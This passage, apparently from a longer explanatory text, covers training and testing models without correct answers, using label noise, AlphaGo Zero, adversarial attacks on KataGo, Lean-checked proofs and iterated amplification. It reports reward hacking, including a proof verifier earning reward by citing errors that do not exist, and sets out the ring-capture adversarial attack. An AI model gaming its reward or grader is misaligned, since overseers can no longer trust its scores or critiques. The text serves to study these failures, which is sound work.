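# Machine learning on tasks without datasets: aiming for superhuman performance when no ground truth exists

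## What it means to train and test a model without correct answers

In machine learning, developers build a computer program, called a model, by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. The examples usually come with answers: photographs with the names of the animals in them, sentences with their translations, exam problems with their solutions. Developers use some of the answers to train the model and hold back others to test it.

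For some tasks, nobody knows the correct answers. In many chess positions no person can name the best move, and some tumours are too faint for any radiologist to see. A model is superhuman at a task when it does the task better than the best people available to judge it, so a developer who wants a superhuman model cannot simply ask people for the answers. The developer needs another way to train the model and to test whether the training worked.

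The ground truth of a question is its correct answer, whether or not anyone knows it. A label is an answer that somebody has recorded for an example and that developers treat as correct in training or testing, though it may be wrong. Practitioners often call their labels "ground truth", which does little harm until models become about as accurate as the labels.

### Labels, demonstrations and rewards

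A training signal is the information used during training to determine which of a model's outputs are better. With labels, the model gives each possible answer a probability, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the labelled answer slightly more probable. It repeats this over thousands or millions of examples. A demonstration is a complete example to copy, such as a worked proof or a good reply to a customer, and the model learns to predict each piece of it from the pieces before. Language models start by learning to predict an enormous amount of text in this way, and a model that has had no further training is called a base model.

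In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own output, something gives that output a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common recipe in which the model attempts the same question several times. The procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less probable.

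That calculation needs only one number per attempt, not a correct answer. The number can come from a known solution, from running a program's tests, from a human judge, or from a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict what a judge would prefer. Reinforcement learning is therefore attractive to developers who have no correct answers. But it is easy for the training to go wrong, because a learned score is only a proxy for what the developer wants, and a model can raise the score without doing the task any better. This is called reward hacking.

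A model trained on human answers can outperform the humans who gave them. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) derives five ways this can happen. The simplest is that people make scattered mistakes, which a model averages out by learning the typical answer. A model can also combine the knowledge of specialists, answering questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about bugs like an entomologist. Cunningham found little evidence of superhuman performance by such models, and explains that many of the tests use human labels as the correct answers, so they would not reveal a model that had surpassed humans.

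A test needs evidence that was not used in training, for two reasons. First, a model can memorise its training examples, scoring perfectly on them but failing on new ones. Second, if the reward is flawed, a model can earn a high reward by exploiting the flaw, and testing it with the same reward will produce another high score without revealing the problem.

### Why the answers are missing

Sometimes correct answers exist or could be produced, but are expensive to obtain. For example, De Wynter (2025) uses text in West Frisian, a language with little labelled data, in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*. People who read West Frisian could be paid to label as much text as needed.

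Sometimes the correct answer is known only later. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines an AI system that finds cancer on a scan where no human can see any. The system's score drops because the human label for that scan is "healthy". A year later, doctors can diagnose the cancer. The diagnosis helps only if somebody goes back and looks at the old scan, which Manheim thinks is unlikely.

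Another problem is that experts can disagree about the right answer. Word sense disambiguation means picking the dictionary sense that a word has in a given sentence. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) had three lexicographers review the hard cases independently, and their agreement was 0.537 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Merging the finest distinctions between senses raised both the experts' agreement and the models' scores, which suggests that some of the original questions had no single right answer. Results can also depend on who settles the disagreements. *Beyond Majority Vote*, a 2026 study of error detection in medical text, built three sets of reference answers. One used only annotators' unanimous verdicts, and the other two added cases settled by medical experts or by fact checkers. The study reports that a good detector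 can look poor if the reference set is incomplete. For some tasks, human opinion determines the right answer. A sentence means roughly what competent readers take it to mean, so a computer has little room to understand it better than all of them.

Some tasks have answers that nobody can produce or check. Manheim gives the example of grandmasters grading a chess program's moves. This method would have worked well for decades from 1970. It would have begun to fail by the late 1990s, because the moves that grandmasters favour are not always the moves that win, and ten years later the grades would have been useless.

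Only this last kind of missing answer is specific to superhuman performance. More money, more time or a better-worded question will solve much of the other three, but adding more grandmasters would not have fixed the grading scheme.

### An answer key that is right 90% of the time

The trouble starts well before models become superhuman, as soon as they are about as accurate as the answer key. Suppose a test has two-option questions, and its key, written by people, is right on 90% of them. Assume at first that a test-taker's mistakes are independent of the key's.

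Suppose a human annotator writes the answer key for a test with two options per question, gets 90% of the answers right, and makes errors that are independent of other test-takers' errors. A perfect model matches the key only when the key is right, so it scores 90%. A model that is right 95% of the time matches the key when both are right (0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005), so it scores 86%. A second human annotator, as accurate as the first, scores 82% (0.81 + 0.01). If a model has instead learned to reproduce the key, mistakes included, its errors are no longer independent of the key's, and it scores 100% even though only 90% of its answers are right.

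| Test-taker | True accuracy | Score against the key |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 100% | 90% |
| Strong model, independent errors | 95% | 86% |
| Second human annotator, independent errors | 90% | 82% |
| Imitator of the key | 90% | 100% |

The imitator comes first, ten points above a model that never makes a mistake.

The independent rows are still in the right order, because a test-taker with true accuracy *a* scores 0.1 + 0.8*a*. The scores cover a narrower range than the true accuracies, but anyone who knew the key's accuracy could calculate one from the other. No independent test-taker can expect to score more than 90%, so a score of 97% would be evidence that the model shares the key's mistakes.

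If a model and its answer key are both 90% accurate, the model scores 80% when its errors never coincide with the key's and 100% when they always do. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) makes this kind of calculation for diagnostic models. It assumes first that the errors line up in the model's favour, then that they line up against it, and treats the difference between the two results as the uncertainty caused by the bad labels.

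Real answer keys have errors at about this rate. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, has been the standard test of image recognition since 2012. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled its 50,000 validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. Under the new labels, the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general model from OpenAI, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. EVA-02, a specialised image model trained on ImageNet's own labels, went from 91.33% to 91.38%. Some of the rise comes from more generous scoring, since the new labels accept any of several objects in a picture. But on the 2,763 single-label images where the new label contradicts the old one, GPT-5.4 was right 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%, although EVA-02 was far ahead on the rest. This is what one would expect if EVA-02 had learned some of the error patterns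 in ImageNet's labels.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a model that comes closer to purely imitating the answer key. They compared the answers of 114 models and looked for questions that stronger models were marked wrong on more often than weaker ones, a good sign that the key is wrong. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, against 38% for its peers. It may have seen the test questions in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to tests of this type, but we can't tell which from the answers alone.

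A bad answer key can also make a model look less capable than it is. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review answers marked wrong on six physics tests. On the three tests built from public exercises, the key, the question or the grading program was at fault in 148 of 152 such cases. One program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same number. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit. The higher score covers only 116 of the original 202 questions. For this test, the auditors also examined only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, so they would have missed any wrong key that the model happened to match.

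Using a strong model's answers as the answer key has the same problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. This happens because, as in the table, a judge marks shared mistakes as correct and gives no credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong.

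### Certifying a model from agreement alone

If the answer key is only another fallible opinion, one can treat it as such and estimate the accuracy of each opinion from the pattern of agreement among them. Statisticians and computer scientists have long worked on this problem. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, estimated accuracies from predictions alone by assuming that the classifiers make independent errors. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, started from the intuition that classifiers which agree are more likely to be correct, added logical constraints between answers, and came within a few percent of the true accuracy on four data sets.

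*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023) gives a way to test whether a classifier is superhuman without knowing the correct answers. The method computes an upper bound on the average human annotator's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's accuracy. If the model's lower bound is above the annotator's upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

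The ceiling on annotators' average accuracy comes from how often they agree with each other. Two annotators agree whenever both are right, and they may also agree when both are wrong. If one annotator's being right never makes another less likely to be right, both are right at least as often as the product of their accuracies. Averaged over all pairs, the agreement rate is therefore at least the square of the average accuracy, so the average accuracy is at most the square root of the agreement rate. The annotators in the example above, each 90% accurate with independent errors, agree 82% of the time, which gives a ceiling of 90.6%, close to their true accuracy.

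Xu and colleagues use the model's agreement with the annotators' combined answer, usually a majority vote, as a lower bound on its true accuracy. Agreement and accuracy differ only where the combined answer is wrong, and there they assume that the model is at least as likely to give the correct answer as any particular wrong one. Under this assumption, the model's true accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the annotators, which is what an ordinary benchmark score measures.

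In the 90% example, a perfect model scores 90% against a single annotator, just under the 90.6% ceiling, so it fails to qualify. It qualifies easily when scored against the majority vote of three such annotators, which is right 97.2% of the time. The method therefore needs several annotators per question.

Xu and colleagues found that both assumptions held on two toy tasks with known answers, identifying the most common colour and the most common shape in a picture. They then tested language tasks. For classifying film-review sentences as positive or negative, the ceiling for the average annotator was 96.0% in its strict form and 93.9% in a less cautious form that leaves out each annotator's agreement with themselves. A model named StructBERT exceeded both with 97.1%. With five grades of sentiment instead of two, the best model scored 59.1%, below the lowest ceiling of 66.0%. On natural language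 inference, which involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the ceilings were 90.4% and 87.9%, and a model named SemBERT exceeded both with 91.9%.

Confidence in these results varies a lot. It was above 99.9% for SemBERT, which was tested on 10,000 items, and at most 62% for StructBERT, which was tested on 1,821. "Superhuman" is also a generous term, because the models are compared with the average paid annotator. That is the weakest of the standards Cunningham distinguishes, and well short of beating the best person at the task. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues more broadly that language benchmarks have serious flaws in how they compare people with models.

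Shared errors do worse damage, and their effect depends on who shares them. If annotators share mistakes with each other, they agree more, the ceiling rises, and the method becomes too cautious. If the model shares mistakes with the annotators, the floor can rise above the model's true accuracy. Suppose ten people answer 100 two-option questions. Everyone gets 80 of them right. On each of the other 20, seven of the ten people give the wrong answer, though not always the same seven. The average annotator is right 86% of the time, and pairs of annotators agree on about 90.7% of the questions, which puts the ceiling at 95.2%. A model that reproduces the majority vote scores 100% and is certified as better than the average annotator. But the majority is wrong on all 20 of the harder questions, so the model's true accuracy is 80%, six points below the average annotator's. A longer test of the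 same kind would only raise the confidence figure, which accounts for luck in the choice of questions but not for shared errors.

A model trained on human labels may well share human mistakes. Models also share many mistakes with each other. On one collection of four-option questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Larger and more accurate models overlapped more, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) show that accuracy is a poor guide to how many errors models share. Two checkers that wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims will both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent,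 and up to 5% of the time if they are not.

Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small number of true answers to test the assumptions, which they say can fail if, for example, annotators collude. This is sound advice when true answers are hard to get, but it can't be followed when no one can get them.

De Wynter tests the judge by questioning it rather than by measuring agreement rates. For each item, the judge must produce a similar one and then pass one of two challenges, picked at random, about how the two correspond. Under the proof's assumptions, a judge that is bluffing passes *r* rounds with probability (1/4)^*r*, or 1 in 64 for three rounds. But the proof also assumes that the correct label follows from a stated list of criteria. If the user wrote the list, the guarantee covers agreement with that list, which may not match the truth.

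### When checking is easier than producing

People can sometimes recognise a correct answer that they could not find themselves. A four-digit combination lock has 10,000 possible codes, so finding the right one may take an afternoon, but checking a proposed code takes one tug. The generation-verification gap is the difference in difficulty between producing an answer and checking it. Where the gap is wide, people can supervise a model that is much better than they are at the task.

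Models can also be better at checking answers than at producing them. Finding a route that visits every town on a large map exactly once and returns to the start can require a huge search, while checking a proposed route only requires following it on the map. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses this puzzle and proves that a model can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones while becoming hardly any better at producing right ones.

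Some answers are about as hard to check as they are to produce. To check a claim about where an obscure poet was born, one more or less has to know where the poet was born. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an evaluation that found no gap between producing and checking answers on a set of factual questions, but it disputes the interpretation that facts have no such gap. It also cites other work in which models were better at producing answers than at checking them. Methods that rely on checking being easier are also fragile when the checker makes mistakes, since a model that makes thousands of attempts will eventually produce a wrong answer that passes.

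### Practising on a task with known answers

Researchers need correct answers to check whether a method works without them. Most therefore choose a stand-in task whose answers they have, withhold those answers from the method during the experiment, and then use them to score the result. Researchers first tested iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for hard questions from solutions to easier ones, on algorithmic problems of this kind.

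Testing a method on a stand-in task is useful only if success there carries over to the real task, where nobody can confirm it. The two tasks differ in at least one respect, because only the stand-in has known answers. People can do the stand-in task, so a language model has probably read a great deal of text by people doing it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), in which a weaker model teaches a stronger one, warns that this may make it artificially easy to draw good answers out of the stronger model. Human mistakes may also be scattered on the easy questions of a stand-in but all lean the same way on the hard questions of the real task, where a majority vote would not correct them. Finally, researchers working on a stand-in can look at the hidden answers between attempts and keep whichever version of the method scored best, but on the real task they would have no scores to choose by.

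Stand-in experiments, which test a method on a task with known answers, still have value, because a method that fails there is hard to trust on a task without them. But researchers also have to argue that success on the first task will carry over to the second, and that argument may be weak. For any attempt to train or test a model without correct answers, we should therefore ask what replaces the answers and how the researchers check the replacement.

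## Go and formal proof: tasks where rules replace labels

In most Go positions nobody knows the best move, but once a game is over, a simple program can count the points and determine the winner. Similarly, nobody may know how to prove a conjecture, but a proof-checking program can check whether a proposed proof written in its formal language is complete. People write the rules once, and a computer applies them to as many games or proofs as a model can produce.

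Yang and colleagues group game outcomes and the acceptance of formal proofs as rewards that come from a model's environment, and they note that people still supply the rules. By contrast, in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) class a reward as intrinsic to the model when the model earns it by agreeing with the majority of its own answers.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned to play

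Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly from records of human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games.

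AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network that takes a board position and produces two outputs: a probability *p* for each possible move, and a number *v* between −1 and +1 that estimates whether the player to move will win. The network starts with random weights, so both outputs are useless at first.

Before each move, the program looks ahead by tree search. It explores 1,600 lines of play, and at each step along a line it picks the move with the highest value of

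*Q* + *c* · *p* · √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *Q* is the average *v* of the positions the search has reached through that move, *n* is the number of times it has tried the move, *N* is the number of times it has tried any move from the same position, and *c* is a constant. Early in the search, the second term favours moves to which the network gives a high probability. This term shrinks as *n* grows, so *Q* matters more later. Each line stops at a position new to the search. The network evaluates that position, and the program updates *Q* for every move that led there. When the search ends, the moves' shares of the visits form a new set of probabilities, π.

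Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%, but looking ahead shows that A loses a large group of stones. The search then spends most of its visits on B, and π might be 15% for A and 70% for B. The program chooses its move from π and plays both sides this way until the game ends. The rules then determine the result *z*, which is +1 for positions where the player to move went on to win and −1 for the rest.

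Every position in the finished game is now a training example with two targets, π for the move probabilities and *z* for the estimate of who will win. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *k*‖θ‖²

The squared term measures the error in predicting the winner. If the network's estimate was 0.6 and the player lost, the error is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56. The sum runs over the possible moves. The loss is lowest when *p* matches π, so training raises the probability of move B. The last term, with its small constant *k*, keeps the network's internal numbers θ from growing large, which makes the network less likely to memorise its examples.

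The network improves by learning to imitate the search, which plays better than the network does alone. The improved network then makes the next search better. Each new version of the network also played 400 games against the best version so far, and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. The rules of Go determined the results of these test games, just as they determined the results used for training.

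After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a program that had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on expert human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but lost to it. Ranking the two programs by how well they predicted professionals' moves would therefore have placed the weaker player first.

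The result *z* correctly records who won the game, but it can be wrong about who was ahead during play, because the same program played both sides and may have missed a winning reply for either.

### A weak opponent that beats KataGo

KataGo, an open-source Go program trained in much the same way, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for its weaknesses by training another program, the adversary, to beat it.

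KataGo stayed fixed while the adversary learned from its own moves, unlike in ordinary self-play, where both sides learn. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Wang and colleagues could run that network on any position but did not use its internal numbers. The adversary began by playing at random and would have lost every game against a strong opponent, so it first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then later versions and ones that searched more.

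Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass, which ended the game, while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. This was easy to fix. Once the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, the same adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary against the corrected KataGo. This one gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. The strategy also works on the original KataGo, even when KataGo examines a very large number of positions before each move.

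| Positions KataGo examines per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on a fast home computer.

The adversary is bad at Go, and human amateurs beat it. It wins only because KataGo badly misjudges the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically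 anyone.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way. At one setting, the old adversary then lost all 50 games. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of its games against the improved KataGo, which searched 4,096 positions per move, using a slight variation of the same attack.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three stronger attempts to close the gap. The first was a later KataGo with much more of this training. The second was a KataGo trained over nine rounds, in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo learned to resist it. The third was a Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the usual type was to blame. New adversaries beat all three often enough to matter, even when the programs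 searched 65,536 positions per move.

| Defence | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Different type of network | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. Another adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round KataGo when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found it easy to defend against any one fixed attack, and think that training on enough different attacks might eventually work. Still, the successful attacks were mostly variants of the ring trick, and the variants that defeated KataGo look almost the same to a human player. The researchers have ruled out the type of network as the cause and now suspect self-play, because training only against an equal gives a program little incentive to explore strange positions.

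Every game was scored exactly, but a win rate is an average over the games played, so it gives no information about positions that never came up. Suppose one ordinary game in a thousand contains such a ring, and a program loses all of those games. A match of 100 games would still have a 90% chance of containing no such ring (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited this weakness.

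Anyone who relies on a superhuman program should therefore have someone search for its failures as well as count its successes. In Go, this is possible without a human expert, because the rules also determine who wins when an adversary plays against the program. Researchers can also look for contradictions in a program's evaluations, as they have with chess engines.

### What Lean checks, and how AlphaProof learns from it

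Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. A user writes a statement, such as "there are infinitely many primes", and then a proof in enough detail that a computer can follow every step. A small program at the core of Lean, the kernel, checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms and previously checked theorems. If a step is missing, the kernel rejects the proof, whether a person or a model wrote it.

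DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Hubert and colleagues describe in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), bases its reward on whether Lean accepts a proof. It treats proving as a one-player game. The position consists of the statements still to prove and the facts available. A move is a line of Lean code, such as an instruction to argue by induction, and the player wins when nothing remains to prove. As in AlphaGo Zero, a network suggests moves and estimates how far the position is from a win, a tree search looks ahead, and the network learns from the results.

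A Go program always has an opponent of its own strength to practise against, but AlphaProof has no opponent, so it needs a large supply of problems at a suitable level. Hubert and colleagues used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations were inaccurate, but this did little harm to training because Lean can still check a proof or disproof of a mistranslated problem. For especially hard problems, AlphaProof also generated and trained on many variants of each problem.

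After people translated the questions by hand, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry system, it reached silver-medal standard. However, it took up to three days on a problem, while contestants have nine hours for all six.

Lean's reward has an advantage over a Go result because Lean checks each proof before anyone relies on it. A Go program's win rate describes its past games and doesn't guarantee that its next move is good. A model that fails on 99 problems out of 100 is still useful if Lean rejects the 99 failures. An adversary could make such a model waste time, but would have to find a bug in Lean to get a false theorem accepted.

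### The results of October 2026

The Olympiad is a stand-in for problems with no known answer, since its organisers know the answers. In October 2026, AI models produced checked proofs for problems that nobody had solved.

OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers on October 6. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 372 problems. OpenAI listed 63% of them as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues call this normal for mathematics at this level.

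On October 26 OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Under the conjecture, waves that concentrate in one place cannot stay extremely focused for long. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's models proved the conjecture in every dimension, which also settles two other well-known problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. The models finished the proof on October 18 and had a Lean version the next day, according to InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026).

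The same announcement included a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a logic problem in which one must decide whether some choice of true and false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every choice takes about 2^*n* steps. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero, so that cleverness could make *c* smaller but never get rid of it. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a much smaller factor, OpenAI's algorithm takes

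2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)

steps. The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn*, however small *c* is. Anthropic published a refutation of its own, also with a Lean proof, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

Researchers had built many other results on this hypothesis, and most of them thought it was true. Experts writing an answer key would probably have gotten this one wrong, but their opinion doesn't affect whether a proof checker accepts a proof.

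### What the checker leaves to people

Lean verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it doesn't check that the statement expresses what people had in mind, which is easy to get wrong. For example, the claim that *a* − *b* is never negative for whole numbers *a* and *b* is false, since 3 − 5 = −2. But if someone enters *a* and *b* as natural numbers, Lean will accept a valid proof of the claim, because its subtraction for natural numbers stops at zero and 3 − 5 comes out as 0.

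A mistake like this is harmless while AlphaProof is training, but it matters a great deal when somebody announces a theorem. A model that searches for any proof that passes may find the loophole in a badly written statement before the people who wrote it do. When Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems.

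Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, read the Lean statement about the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, though with a somewhat weaker bound than the paper's main theorem. The weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis. Reading the statement takes much less work than checking the proof, which is why formal proof is so useful for overseeing models. But it still requires someone who knows the field, and hundreds of theorems released in one day are a lot to read.

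The papers that accompany a formal proof may also make claims that Lean has not checked. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that is continuously equivalent to the four-dimensional sphere but not smoothly equivalent to it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof for one such space. One is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the papers also state that there are infinitely many, which the Lean proof for the single example does not cover.

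Lean also doesn't measure whether a theorem is useful. Szeider calculated that the version of the new 3-SAT algorithm with the best bound does anything cleverer than trying every possibility only for inputs with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow adds that the result gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, and that older results which assumed the hypothesis may still be true, since they have lost their support but have not been refuted. People who know the subject had to work out these limits, and a proof can have all of them and still pass Lean's check.

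Even a formally checked proof can be hard for people to understand. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise groups to study them. The page for Anthropic's 3-SAT paper is labelled "Human understanding: some parts". In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a researcher complains that another OpenAI paper spends pages on routine preparation and then introduces the crucial idea without comment, and adds that having a Lean proof "doesn't give me any understanding".

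Mathematicians have started to fill this gap, often with AI's help. After OpenAI proved a result about prime numbers, that Landau-Siegel zeros do not exist, mathematicians spent the following weeks posting simpler and simpler versions of the proof, one only three pages long. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column that he asks an AI for the main ideas and then fills in the details himself. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali did similar work on the 3-SAT result within days. People can simplify a correct proof even if none of them could have found it.

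### Proofs in ordinary language

Most mathematical proofs are written in ordinary language, and many subjects lack the formal definitions that Lean would need. Along with its two October theorems, OpenAI announced a result in quantum physics, which a separate group of outside scientists is to assess. A model that learns from ordinary-language proofs needs a judge that can read them, and that judge can make mistakes.

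Training such a judge takes a lot of work. For DeepSeekMath-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Shao and colleagues (2025) had experts grade model-written proofs of competition problems, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a serious error. The researchers then trained another model, the verifier, to critique and grade proofs, with a higher reward the closer its grade was to the expert's.

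A verifier can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right grade while citing errors that aren't there. So Shao and colleagues trained another model, again starting from experts' judgements, to check whether the errors cited in a critique were real and justified the grade. When they added its score to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the critiques, as scored by the checking model itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed as accurate as before.

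The verifier's grades then became the reward for a model that writes proofs. That model must also grade its own work, and about a quarter of its reward depends on how well it does so. It therefore earns more reward by admitting an error than by hiding it. As its proofs improved, they became harder to grade. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with repeated critiques, keeping a reported fault only if most of several further checks confirmed it. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure supplied all the new grades.

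The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Human experts could mark those answers, but they might not be able to mark a proof of an open problem. The grade would then depend on models that have much in common, since the proof-writer begins each round as a copy of the verifier. If both models miss the same kind of gap in a proof, repeating the check will not reveal it.

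## Iterated amplification: building answers from easier questions

Iterated amplification trains a model on answers that a person puts together from the model's own answers to easier questions. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduces the method with the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. The question is too big for one person to judge well, there are no rules like those of Go or Lean to settle it, and evidence about how a design worked out would take about ten years to arrive. But a person can split it into smaller questions, such as what each design would cost and which passengers it would serve badly, and keep splitting until the questions are easy.

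Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, recommend the method for tasks that meet three conditions:

- The goal is to outperform people, or to solve cases that are too hard for them.
- Nobody can provide enough demonstrations or rewards to train a model to that level.
- People can solve easy cases and know roughly how to approach hard ones.

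The first two conditions describe the problem of missing answers, and the third describes what the method offers instead of those answers. Ought, a research organisation, studied the same problem with human experts. Its founder, Stuhlmüller, gives the example of someone deciding whether to have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses. Two experts give plausible but opposite advice. The patient can't wait years to see who was right, and doesn't know enough to check the experts' reasoning. But the patient can check an answer to "Which factors do the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss?" by reading the posts. Ought proposes judging the big answer through a series of small questions like this one, an approach it calls factored evaluation.

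In Ought's early experiments, participants had to choose between two answers to a question about a Wikipedia article they had not read, such as one on a wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier from ice and wood pulp. One expert had read the article and answered honestly, while another tried to mislead the participant. By asking for the best argument for an answer and then for objections to it, a participant could reduce the disagreement to a choice between two quotations. At the time of the talk, Stuhlmüller hoped to know within a year whether this worked reliably, even for a limited set of questions.

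### How the training loop works

Each round of iterated amplification has four steps:

1. A person takes a question and thinks of smaller questions that would help to answer it.
2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Training adjusts the model to give the combined answer directly, without splitting the question.

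Steps 1 to 3 are called amplification because a person working with several copies of the model can answer harder questions than the model can alone. Step 4, called distillation, replaces this slow procedure with a single call to the model. The improved model then answers the smaller questions in the next round, so the person can take on harder ones.

At the start, the model's answers are random, and the person can answer only questions that need no help. The model learns those answers first and builds on them. To save the person's time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and use it to produce the training examples.

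Distillation reduces the number of calls to the model. If every question splits into ten and the splitting goes five levels deep, a single answer requires 100,000 calls at the bottom level alone. With distillation, each new training example requires only about ten. But the model can't always learn to answer a question without splitting it. Evans and colleagues point out that a small network cannot learn to multiply large numbers in a single step, even when trained on correct answers.

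AlphaGo Zero's training has the same structure, with search in place of a person splitting questions and combining the answers. The big difference is that AlphaGo Zero also learns from who won each game. Iterated amplification has no outside score, so a good answer is whatever the person's method produces. If the person gives too little weight to construction costs when comparing transit designs, the model will learn to do the same.

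### Two rounds on a small map

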